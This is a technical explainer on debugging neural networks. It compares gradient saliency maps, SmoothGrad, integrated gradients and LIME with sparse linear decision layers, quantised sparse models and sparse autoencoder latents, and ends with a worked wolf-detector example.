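# LIME and saliency maps compared with sparse linear models over learned features for debugging neural networks

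## Debugging a network, and how saliency maps and LIME work

Debugging a neural network means finding out why a trained network makes mistakes, or soon will, so that someone can fix the training data or the network. In ordinary software somebody wrote the faulty rule, but a network learns its rules through training, which adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A wrong rule can fit those examples too. Held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled examples kept out of training, often fails to reveal the problem because those examples usually come from the same collection and share its quirks. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. It relied partly on the word "Posting",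 which is unrelated to either subject but appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class.

The best-known debugging aids are post-hoc explanations, which describe a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. A saliency map, also known as a feature attribution, scores every pixel or word of an input by how much it mattered to one prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), by Ribeiro and colleagues, scores patches of an image by hiding some of them and recording how the output changes. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) instead rebuilds the last layer of the network so that each class depends on only a few internal features, which a person can then inspect. The aim is to help designers discover behaviour they had not expected, not to characterise the whole decision process.

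### Three sources of bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a model bug as contamination in learning or prediction that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. The paper sorts bugs by where the contamination enters.

A bug may come from the training data. If every bird in the training photographs has blue sky behind it, the network can learn to identify birds by the sky, much as a wolf detector that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built to be flawed relied on snow. Such a cue is called a spurious correlation because it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Bugs can also be in the model parameters, for instance when a coding error resets some of the trained weights to random values. Finally, a sound network can fail on its test inputs because they differ from the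 training images or were preprocessed differently. The first problem calls for new data, the second for reloading the weights, and the third for a change to the preprocessing code, so a tool that shows only that something is wrong leaves much of the diagnosis to the user.

Some notation helps to place these bugs. Wong and colleagues split a classifier into a feature extractor and a linear decision layer:

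f(x) = W h(x) + b

Here x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The vector h(x) holds the learned features, which are numbers that the network computes from the input in its earlier layers. The matrix W is the decision layer, with one row of weights per class, and b is a vector of constants. For a single class c the score is a weighted sum of learned features:

f_c(x) = b_c + Σₖ W_ck hₖ(x)

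The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, h(x) has 2,048 entries, so W has about two million weights for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. Contaminated training data distort both h and W during training, and a parameter bug damages them afterwards. A test-time bug is in the input x and leaves both intact.

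### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a case in which importance is obvious. If a class score were a linear function of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel counts. The score of a deep network is far from linear. Close to one particular image x₀, however, a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives

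w = ∂f_c/∂x at x₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing w takes one forward pass of the image through the network and one backward pass from the class score to the pixels. The map then shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute value among its colour channels, so the score is more sensitive to brighter pixels.

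By the chain rule, ∂f_c/∂x = Σₖ W_ck ∂hₖ/∂x, so the saliency map adds up the contributions of all the learned features at each pixel. A viewer cannot tell which features made a region bright, or how many did.

Colouring the map also involves decisions. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute gradient values give clearer pictures on ImageNet than signed ones, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background have gradients of opposite sign. They also cap the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

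Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the speckle might be faithful, in that the network might really depend on scattered pixels, but they suspected another cause: the derivative swings sharply over tiny distances. They moved along a short line from one image to another that a human could not tell from it. The network classified every image on the way correctly, and the derivatives for a single pixel still changed a great deal. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the swings out. It adds random Gaussian noise to n copies of the image, computes a gradient map M_c for each copy and takes the mean:

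M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M_c(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad's maps looked best with a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than about 50 noisy copies of the image hardly changed them. The maps were judged only by how they looked, since nobody knew what the correct map was. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that the early gradient methods all appeared without any quantitative evaluation. SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, but that isn't evidence that they reflect the network more accurately.

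Averaging does little to fix a different defect, saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(a) = max(0, a) is a function that many networks apply at each internal unit. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map scores the only input as irrelevant, although the output depends entirely on it. In a photograph, a gradient map can miss even the most obvious cue in the same way, if the evidence is so strong that a small change to it no longer affects the score.

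Sundararajan and colleagues therefore collect gradients over a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adds up the gradients on the way, and multiplies the total for each pixel by the distance that the pixel value has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

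In the one-variable example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions always sum to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, they approximate the integral to within 5% with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients.

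Any pixel with the same value as the baseline gets an attribution of zero, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as zero, a map that multiplies gradients by pixel values can never highlight the ball, even if the network recognises it.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, devised it to picture what units deep inside a network respond to. On its way back to the pixels the derivative has to cross layer upon layer of ReLU units. Let a be the input that a unit received on the forward pass and g the signal that now arrives at it from above. The rules are:

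- ordinary backpropagation passes g on if a > 0, and otherwise passes on zero;
- the deconvolutional network, an earlier method, passes g on if g > 0;
- guided backpropagation passes g on only if both a > 0 and g > 0.

The extra condition in guided backpropagation removes signals from units that would lower the score, which makes the maps much sharper. The maps are no longer gradients, and Springenberg and colleagues describe the result as an "imputed" version of the gradient. When Smilkov and colleagues compared four methods by eye, guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but seemed the worst at separating two objects in the same picture.

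A crisp saliency map does not help with debugging if it does not depend on the faulty part of the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map useful for debugging must at least change when the network's parameters change, because the parameters encode what the network has learned. The plain gradient of a linear model meets this requirement because it consists of the model's parameters. A map computed with an altered backward pass is not guaranteed to meet it.

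### LIME

LIME uses only the images that go into a classifier and the probabilities that come out, so it works with any classifier and needs no access to the inside of the network. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) documents the image version of LIME and the default settings of its public code. The code explains the prediction for an image x as follows.

1. It cuts x into d superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The default algorithm for this is quickshift, and d is often around 100.
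2. It makes 1,000 altered copies of x. For copy i it tosses a fair coin for every patch j. If zᵢⱼ = 1 the patch stays as it is, and if zᵢⱼ = 0 the code paints it over with its own mean colour.
3. It runs the copies through the network and records the output yᵢ for the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/2ν²), where Dᵢ is the cosine distance between zᵢ and the vector of ones that represents the intact image. The kernel width ν is 0.25. The more patches are off, the lower the weight.
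5. It fits a linear model that predicts yᵢ from the zᵢⱼ, and highlights the patches with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

Ribeiro and colleagues state the general objective as minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here g is the simple model, L measures how badly g matches f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ω penalises complexity. For sparse linear models this becomes

minimise over β: Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)², with at most K of the βⱼ different from zero

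An exact search for the best K patches is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K patches with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and pushes many of them to zero. They then refit the model on those patches by least squares. The image code that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse instead defaults to ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and normally leaves all of them nonzero, so the explanation is sparse only because the user looks at the top few patches.

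When the kernel is very wide, the coefficient βⱼ is the network's average output over copies with patch j visible, minus its average output over copies with patch j hidden. This follows from a formula that Garreau and Mardaoui prove.

The user chooses four of LIME's settings, and each can change the explanation. One is the segmentation method, which divides the image into patches. Quickshift groups pixels by colour and position, without identifying objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists zebra stripes, partly hidden objects and noisy medical images among the cases where segmentation produces poor patches. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation methods on biological images and found that the alternatives to quickshift marked fewer irrelevant areas. Segmentation matters for debugging because a cue that shares its patch with something else cannot get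 a separate score.

The fill-in value causes a subtler problem. If the replacement colour is close to the original, hiding the patch barely changes the image, so the patch's coefficient stays near zero however important it is. The outline of a painted-over patch can also reveal what it contained. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight colour rules on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. None ranked the band-aid's patch first, although the gradients suggested that it influenced the prediction. Lindl and colleagues then filled the hidden patches with an inpainting network, which generates plausible surroundings. They also widened the holes by a few pixels, because leftover edges sometimes let the network redraw the hidden object. This version ranked the band-aid first. Its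 altered images were also much closer to real photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance of 6.7 against 30.5 for mean-colour filling (lower is closer). The band-aid is a single hand-picked example, but it shows that the default fill can miss a large and obvious object.

The kernel width sets how local the explanation is, and the default makes it less local than you might expect from LIME's name. With 100 patches, each with a one-half chance of being hidden, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 patches hidden. By the formula for πᵢ, a copy with 40 hidden patches gets a weight of 0.67, one with 50 gets 0.50 and one with 60 gets 0.34. The linear model is therefore fitted to images with roughly half the picture missing. Copies close to the original would get higher weights, but they almost never occur in the sample.

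LIME generates altered copies of an image at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME. Using more copies reduces the variation between runs, but each copy requires a network query. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image network Inception.

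LIME cannot reveal some bugs, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so LIME cannot represent it by the presence or absence of patches.

Saliency maps depend on similar choices, such as the baseline in integrated gradients or the noise level in SmoothGrad. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Debugging results from a single attribution method therefore depend on its settings as well as on the network.

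### Patches, concepts and learned features

People usually describe a bug in terms of concepts, such as stripes or skin colour, rather than pixels or patches. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which lets users test a network for such concepts. The user supplies example images of a concept, and TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on those images from its activations on random images. The classifier gives a direction in activation space that represents the concept. The TCAV score of a class is the fraction of its images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. It therefore covers a whole class at once, but only for concepts the user thought to test.

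LIME is itself a sparse linear model, at least in its original form. Linearity and sparsity are therefore not what separates it from the approach of Wong and colleagues. The two models are

LIME: f_c(x̃) ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ zⱼ, for altered copies x̃ of one image

decision layer: f_c(x) = b_c + Σₖ W_ck hₖ(x), for every image x

LIME and the sparse linear model use different variables. In LIME, zⱼ indicates whether a patch of the picture is visible, which the network itself never computes. The sparse linear model uses the learned features hₖ(x), which the network computes and adds up to get its score.

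The βⱼ and the weights W also differ in scope. The βⱼ hold for one image, and nothing connects patch 17 of one photograph with patch 17 of the next. Ribeiro and colleagues met this problem when they designed a way to summarise a model with a few representative explanations. In text, they could total a word's importance across documents because the same word recurs. For images, they would have needed a measure comparable between patches of different pictures, and they left that to later work. The weights W are the same for every input, and row c lists everything the last step can use to recognise class c. This list helps only if it is short enough to read and someone can tell what each hₖ responds to. Wong and colleagues shorten it with the elastic net, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. Their tools for finding out what a feature responds to include LIME, with hₖ in place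 of the class score.

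## How a sparse linear layer over learned features is built

The usual decision layer is dense, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero. Wong and colleagues replace it with a sparse layer, in which each class has only a few nonzero weights:

1. They freeze the feature extractor h and compute h(x) for every training example.
2. They standardise each feature, so that it has mean zero and variance one.
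3. They fit a new linear layer from the standardised features to the labels with the elastic net, once for each of 100 penalty strengths.
4. They compare these layers on a tenth of the training data, which they kept out of the fit, and take the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best.

The new decision layer is trained to predict the labels without using the old one, whereas LIME fits its linear model to the network's outputs.

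### The elastic net

For a single output y and N training examples, the elastic net solves

minimise over w and w₀: (1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀ − Σₖ wₖ h̃ₖ(xᵢ))² + λ Σₖ [α|wₖ| + ½(1 − α)wₖ²]

where h̃ₖ is the standardised version of feature k. The first term measures how badly the layer predicts the labels, and the second penalises large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute and the squared sizes of the weights. For classification a logistic loss replaces the squared error. Without standardisation, a feature with a wide numerical range could have a large effect on the score through a small weight, and so largely escape the penalty.

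The absolute penalty produces the zeros. Its slope stays at λα however small the weight becomes, so a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if moving the weight away from zero reduces the prediction error faster than the penalty grows. The squared penalty's slope shrinks with the weight, so that penalty alone would make weights small without setting them to zero.

The squared penalty helps when features are correlated. Suppose two features are identical and the best fit needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The absolute penalty is the same for weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½), so the lasso, which has only that penalty, could put all the weight on either feature. The sum of squares is 1 for (1, 0) but ½ for (½, ½), so the elastic net divides the weight equally. Highly correlated features therefore tend to enter the layer together. If two features of a wolf detector both respond to snow, the list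 for "wolf" is more likely to contain both.

When λ is large enough, every weight is zero. Wong and colleagues start at the smallest such value and lower λ in even steps on a logarithmic scale, down to a thousandth of it. The resulting sequence of layers, from empty to dense, is the regularisation path. They suggest the order in which features enter the path may indicate how useful each one is to the original network. In their examples, features that entered early looked more closely related to the class.

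### The solver

Wong and colleagues wrote their own solver for the elastic net, glm-saga, because existing statistical software could not handle more than a million images with 2,048 features each. The standard package, glmnet, updates the weights one coordinate at a time, so little of the computation can run in parallel on a graphics card. The usual optimisers for neural networks work poorly with the absolute-value penalty because it has a kink at zero.

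It works through the data in small batches. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, so the solver also keeps the last gradient that it computed for every example. This technique, called SAGA, updates the weights by

w ← w − γ(g_new − g_old + g_avg)

where γ is the learning rate, g_new is the gradient on the current batch, g_old is the stored gradient for the same examples, and g_avg is the average of all stored gradients. The correction removes much of the noise, and the solver can converge without lowering the learning rate.

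Storing the full gradient for one ImageNet picture would take about two million numbers. But for a linear layer, the gradient for example i is aᵢh̃(xᵢ), where aᵢ is the predicted value minus the true one. The features h̃(xᵢ) are already stored, so the solver saves only aᵢ, which has one number per class, or 1,000 per picture.

Each update ends with a proximal step, which applies the penalty. This step moves every weight towards zero by γλα, stopping at zero if the weight would cross it, and then divides the result by 1 + γλ(1 − α). With γλα = 0.02 and α close to 1, a weight of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.03, and a weight of −0.01 becomes exactly zero. The solver starts each new value of λ from the solution for the previous one. This "warm start" saves time because solutions for neighbouring values of λ are similar.

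Wong and colleagues timed both programs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using features from a ResNet-50. With 1,000 examples, glmnet computed the path in 2 minutes and glm-saga in 9. With 3,000 or more, glm-saga was faster, and with all 50,000 it took 33 minutes while glmnet took 776. Part of the difference is due to hardware, because glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga on a graphics card, though glm-saga was designed partly to make use of one. Computing the path for all of ImageNet took about six hours.

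### What sparsity costs

On ImageNet, a layer can be accurate with about 20 of the 2,048 features per class. The layer chosen with the 5% rule classifies 72.24% of test images correctly, compared with 74.03% for the dense layer. On Places-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of scene, accuracy drops more, from 83.30% with the dense layer to 77.40% with the sparse one.

For text, Wong and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences and the toxicity of Wikipedia comments. The sparse toxicity classifiers needed fewer than ten features per class. Sparsity raised accuracy from 72.72% to 77.14% for one insult detector but lowered it from 77.49% to 68.96% for a threat detector.

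The number of features depends on the network as well as the threshold. For a study with human annotators, Wong and colleagues used an ImageNet network made robust to adversarial images (images altered to fool it). Its sparse layer had an average of 39 features per class.

### Reading only the largest weights

A quicker way to get a short list would be to keep the dense layer and look only at the features with the largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by measuring each layer's accuracy with only its k largest-weight features, and then with only the remaining features. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with k = 10 for images and k = 5 for text.

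| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top k | Dense: others | Sparse: all | Sparse: top k | Sparse: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wider network | 77.07 | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.48 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, hardened network | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
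| Sentiment | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 82.47 | 82.33 | 50.00 |

The dense ImageNet layer gets 58.46% accuracy with only its ten heaviest features per class and 55.22% without them, so the evidence for a class is spread over many features. The sparse layer keeps nearly all of its accuracy with only its ten heaviest features and does poorly without them. The dense sentiment classifier is the most extreme case. It performs close to chance with only its five heaviest features and loses almost no accuracy without them, so someone who read only its largest weights would learn very little about how it decides.

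Places-10 is an exception, since the ten features with the largest weights in its dense layer are as accurate as the full set. The remaining features still reach 81.20% accuracy on their own. An engineer who found a spurious correlation among the top ten features and deleted them could not assume the problem was gone, because the remaining features might encode the same cue.

The sparse layers have exceptions too. On three of the twelve comment-classification tasks, including threat detection, accuracy with the top five features fell to exactly 50%. The comment test sets are balanced, so a classifier that gives every comment the same label scores 50%. Removing features can lead to uniform labels by pushing all scores to one side of the threshold, even if the remaining features still rank the comments fairly well. The test therefore measures whether the features with the largest weights can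 reproduce the decisions on their own, which is a stricter requirement than carrying useful information.

### A new model with the old features

A user can list the terms of any score from the sparse layer and check that they add up to it exactly, which LIME's approximation does not allow. But the terms exactly explain only the scores of the new model with the sparse layer. If the dense network is the one in use, they are only a good guess at how it produced its scores.

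A sparse layer can be about as accurate as the original dense layer and still make different predictions. Two classifiers with accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24% could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 54% of the test images, depending on how much their errors overlap. Very frequent disagreement is unlikely because both layers use the same features, but a finding from the sparse model still needs to be checked on the original. Wong and colleagues did this for a toxicity classifier. Appending the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases and the original's in 62.2%. When they edited spurious cues into photographs, the sparse ImageNet model changed its prediction consistently, but the dense one did so only in some cases.

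Whether a bug survives the replacement also depends on where it is. A spurious cue that h has learned remains available to the new layer, which may well use it again because it learns from the same contaminated data. Damage confined to the old weights W disappears, because the refit discards them. The sparse model would then appear to work correctly while the original kept failing. Deploying the sparse model in place of the original removes this discrepancy but sacrifices some accuracy.

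### Sparse layers and linear probes

Fitting a sparse layer closely resembles fitting a sparse linear probe. Both are linear models on frozen activations, and the elastic net can produce either. Once fitted, the sparse layer computes the class scores, whereas the network doesn't use the probe to make predictions.

A network might have two learned features, h₁ for snow and h₂ for fur, and compute its wolf score as 2h₂. A sparse probe for snow puts all its weight on h₁ and can be perfectly accurate, which shows that the network encodes snow in h₁. But adding snow to a picture doesn't change the wolf score, because the decision layer's row for "wolf" is (0, 2), which gives h₁ no weight. An engineer would therefore be wrong to treat the probe as evidence that the network relies on snow to identify wolves.

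Wong and colleagues similarly object that the concepts in concept-based explanations need not be causally linked to the prediction. TCAV partly addresses this by measuring whether a step in the concept's direction raises the class score, which a probe alone does not test.

Researchers often train a linear layer on top of a large, frozen, general-purpose image network to recognise the classes of a new task. They call this layer a "linear probe" too, but its output is the prediction, so it is a decision layer in the sense used here.

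### Retraining the features

Twenty features are still a lot to keep in mind for one class. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) found that limiting glm-saga to five features per class, with the features frozen, reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 58.0%. They instead fix a very sparse layer and then retrain the features to suit it.

Q-SENN's predecessor, the SLDD-Model, selects 50 features from the dense network, uses glm-saga to fit a sparse layer that uses an average of five of them per class, and retrains the network with that layer fixed. An additional loss discourages the features from responding to the same part of the image. Q-SENN also simplifies the weights by setting all but the largest to zero and replacing the remaining ones with +a or −a, where a is their average magnitude, so a feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all. It then alternates between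 recomputing this layer and retraining the features.

Negative weights make a class harder to describe, because the list has to include things that should be absent. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, allow only weights of 0 and 1 and give every class exactly five features. With sₖ = 1 if feature k is among the 50 selected and W_ck = 1 if class c uses it, QPM solves

maximise over s and W: Σ_c Σₖ A_ck W_ck sₖ − Σₖ Σₗ R_kl sₖ sₗ + Σₖ bₖ sₖ

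subject to Σₖ sₖ = 50 and Σₖ W_ck sₖ = 5 for every class. A_ck is the correlation between feature k and the label c over the training images. R_kl penalises the choice of two similar features, and bₖ favours features that respond to a small area of the image. No two classes may have the same five features. Solving an approximate version for ImageNet takes about 11 hours on an ordinary processor, after which the network retrains with the assignment fixed.

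Two classes are easy to compare when their feature lists differ in a single entry. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The model mistook a Doberman whose head was not visible for a Rottweiler, an error that a reader of the two lists could have predicted. Such pairs are rare in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that makes many similar classes share all but one of their features, and accuracy rises slightly.

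| ImageNet model (ResNet-50) | Features retrained for the sparse layer | Nonzero weights | Features per class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | – | any value | 2,048 | 76.1 |
| glm-saga, limited to five | no | any value | 5 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | yes | any value | 5 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | yes | +a or −a | 5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | yes | 1 | 5 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | yes | 1 | 5 | 75.3 |

Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, freeze DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels, instead of retraining it. They train a small adapter that turns DINOv2's description of each image patch into new features, and a QPM layer then assigns five of 50 features to each class. The model correctly identifies 88.3% of birds from 200 species and 94.0% of cars from 196 models, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for a linear probe on DINOv2's summary of the whole image.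 It is just as accurate with four features per class out of 40. On these two narrow tasks, at least, using only a few features per class does not reduce accuracy relative to that probe. However, the features belong to the adapter, so they do not show which of DINOv2's own features a different classifier would rely on.

Retraining can change the behaviour being debugged. Norrenbrock and colleagues tested their models on TravelingBirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background predicts the species during training but not in the test. The dense network got 39.4% right, and a five-feature layer over its frozen features got 36.0%, so making the layer sparse did not remove the weakness. Q-SENN got 67.3%, but it uses both an extra loss and retraining, and the comparison does not show which of them helped. Q-SENN's feature lists describe a model that depends less on backgrounds, so they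 cannot explain the dense network's errors.

A list of five features can also be hard to interpret. With 50 features and five per class, each feature serves 100 ImageNet classes on average, and it may respond to several unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a QPM on birds and cars together and found features that it assigned to both bird and car classes. They then split each feature by grouping the patterns of activity in earlier layers that accompany it. This separated every mixed feature into a bird part and a car part, without any information about which classes were birds and which were cars. Mixed features also appeared with every architecture they tested and on ImageNet.

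### Sparse autoencoder latents

Retraining changes the network to obtain clearer features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for clearer features in the activations that the network already has. It rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, give the standard equations, which in the notation used here are

u = S(ReLU(E(h − p) + e))

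ĥ = Du + p

The encoder E turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector u, whose entries are the latents. The operation S makes u sparse, for example by keeping only the k largest entries. Some designs instead use a threshold or a penalty on absolute values, like the lasso's. The decoder D then rebuilds the activations as ĥ. Its column dⱼ is the direction that latent j adds when it is active. The terms p and e are constants. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and needs no labels. In one experiment, an SAE with 16,384 latents and 380 active per image reproduced 97% of the variance in the activations of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

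If h is the input to the decision layer, substituting the reconstruction into the class score gives

f_c(x) = b_c + W_c·p + Σⱼ (W_c·dⱼ)uⱼ + W_c·(h − ĥ)

where W_c is the row of W for class c. The number W_c·dⱼ is the weight that the original decision layer gives to latent j. Unlike the elastic net, this rewriting leaves the original model in place. The last term is the part of the score that the latents miss, and it can matter for a particular class even when the reconstruction is good on average. Nor does anything make the weights W_c·dⱼ sparse. Few latents are active on any one image, but the list for a class over all images can be very long.

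An SAE can also find latents that hardly affect the output, since its training rewards only reconstruction. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that the network often doesn't use such disentangled features, and that methods that build them into the prediction lose accuracy. A latent's effect can be tested directly by suppressing it and measuring the change in the class scores. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for selected latents from the final feature stage of an aircraft classifier. Several corresponded to recognisable aircraft parts and appeared relevant to the class, though some latents mixed different patterns and their locations in the image were coarse.

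Adding a direction to the activations is another way to test its effect. *Line of Sight* (2025) tests directions that steer the internal representation of models that process both images and text from one ImageNet class to another. A combination of as few as 20 latents steered about as well as the original direction.

Different random seeds or settings produce substantially different sets of latents, according to earlier work that Stępień and colleagues cite, so two engineers could get different lists for the same classifier. Their own method, ClasSAE, uses class labels during training and learns a table of which latents go with which classes. The latents and the table alone classify up to 79.9% of ImageNet images correctly. The version that does this reproduces only 86% of the variance in the activations, so linking latents to classes makes the description of the original network somewhat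 less accurate. The table also gives a long list for each class, about 655 latents on average, because each latent goes with an average of 40 classes.

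## What theory says each method can and cannot show

### The weights inside a saliency map

A saliency map and a decision layer can describe the same class score, and the chain rule connects them:

∂f_c/∂x = Σₖ W_ck ∂hₖ/∂x

Each term multiplies the weight W_ck, which is the same for every image, by the gradient ∂hₖ/∂x, which is a map of how feature k would respond to slight changes in the pixels of one image. The saliency map shows only the sum of these terms. The decision layer shows only the weights, so a reader learns how much each feature counts towards a class, but not where in an image the feature responds, or whether it responds to a given image at all.

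The effects of different features can also cancel in a saliency map. If brightening a pixel raises two features equally, and their weights are +2 and −2, the map is black at that pixel even though both features matter for the class.

Integrated gradients and LIME follow the same rule. Write A(f) for the map that one of these methods produces for a function f. Then

A(f_c) = Σₖ W_ck A(hₖ)

For integrated gradients, this is the linearity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. For LIME on images, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that it holds, apart from sampling noise and a small effect of regularisation. When Wong and colleagues run LIME on a single learned feature to find out what it responds to, they compute one A(hₖ) from this sum.

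The rule holds for class scores and fails for the probabilities that LIME usually explains. If p_c is the softmax probability of class c, its gradient is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂f_c/∂x − Σ_d p_d ∂f_d/∂x)

where d runs over all classes, so the map mixes in the weights of every other class. The bracket also shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1. A very confident prediction can therefore have an almost blank gradient map.

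### A wolf detector worked by hand

Suppose that a faulty wolf detector has just two learned features:

wolf score = 2 × snow + 1 × muzzle − 1.5

It predicts "wolf" when the score is above zero. The muzzle feature is 1 when a wolf's muzzle is visible and 0 otherwise. The snow feature depends on the whiteness a of the background, which runs from 0 to 1:

snow = 3a − 0.6, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

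The feature stays at 0 until a reaches 0.2, then rises, and stays at 1 from about a = 0.53. This detector misses a wolf on dark grass, which scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and mistakes a husky on bright snow for a wolf, because the husky scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 even without a wolf's muzzle. The table shows each method's result for the background in three pictures of wolves.

| Background | a | Snow feature | Wolf score | Gradient | LIME, black fill | Integrated gradients from black | Weight in the layer |
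|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright snow | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patchy snow | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Dark grass | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

By the chain rule, the gradient is the weight, 2, times the slope of the snow feature. The slope is 3 while the feature is rising and 0 elsewhere. On bright snow the feature has saturated and its slope is 0, so the background is black in the gradient map even though snow contributes most to the score in that picture. The map is brightest on patchy snow, where snow contributes less.

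Integrated gradients start from a black picture and raise the whiteness a steadily to 0.8. The gradient is 6 between a = 0.2 and a = 0.53, which is 5/12 of the path, so the attribution is 0.8 × 6 × 5/12 = 2. LIME can treat the background and the muzzle as two patches and paint hidden patches black. The four copies of the picture then score 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The formula −1.5 + 2z₁ + z₂ fits all four exactly, where z₁ is 1 if the background is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and z₂ is the same for the muzzle. A regression without a penalty therefore returns 2 for the background and 1 for the muzzle, whatever weights the copies have.

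By default, LIME instead fills each hidden region with that region's mean colour. Hiding an evenly white background then leaves the picture unchanged, so the background's coefficient is 0.

For the wolf on grass, all three methods give the background zero. The detector missed this wolf because there was no snow, and none of the methods can score something that is absent from both the picture and the black reference picture. The layer still has a weight of 2 on a feature whose current value is 0, so a reader can see that two points are missing. But the feature is labeled only "feature 1", and it could just as well respond to white fur or an overcast sky as to snow. To name it, someone has to look at pictures that activate it and use LIME or a similar method to find out which part of them matters.

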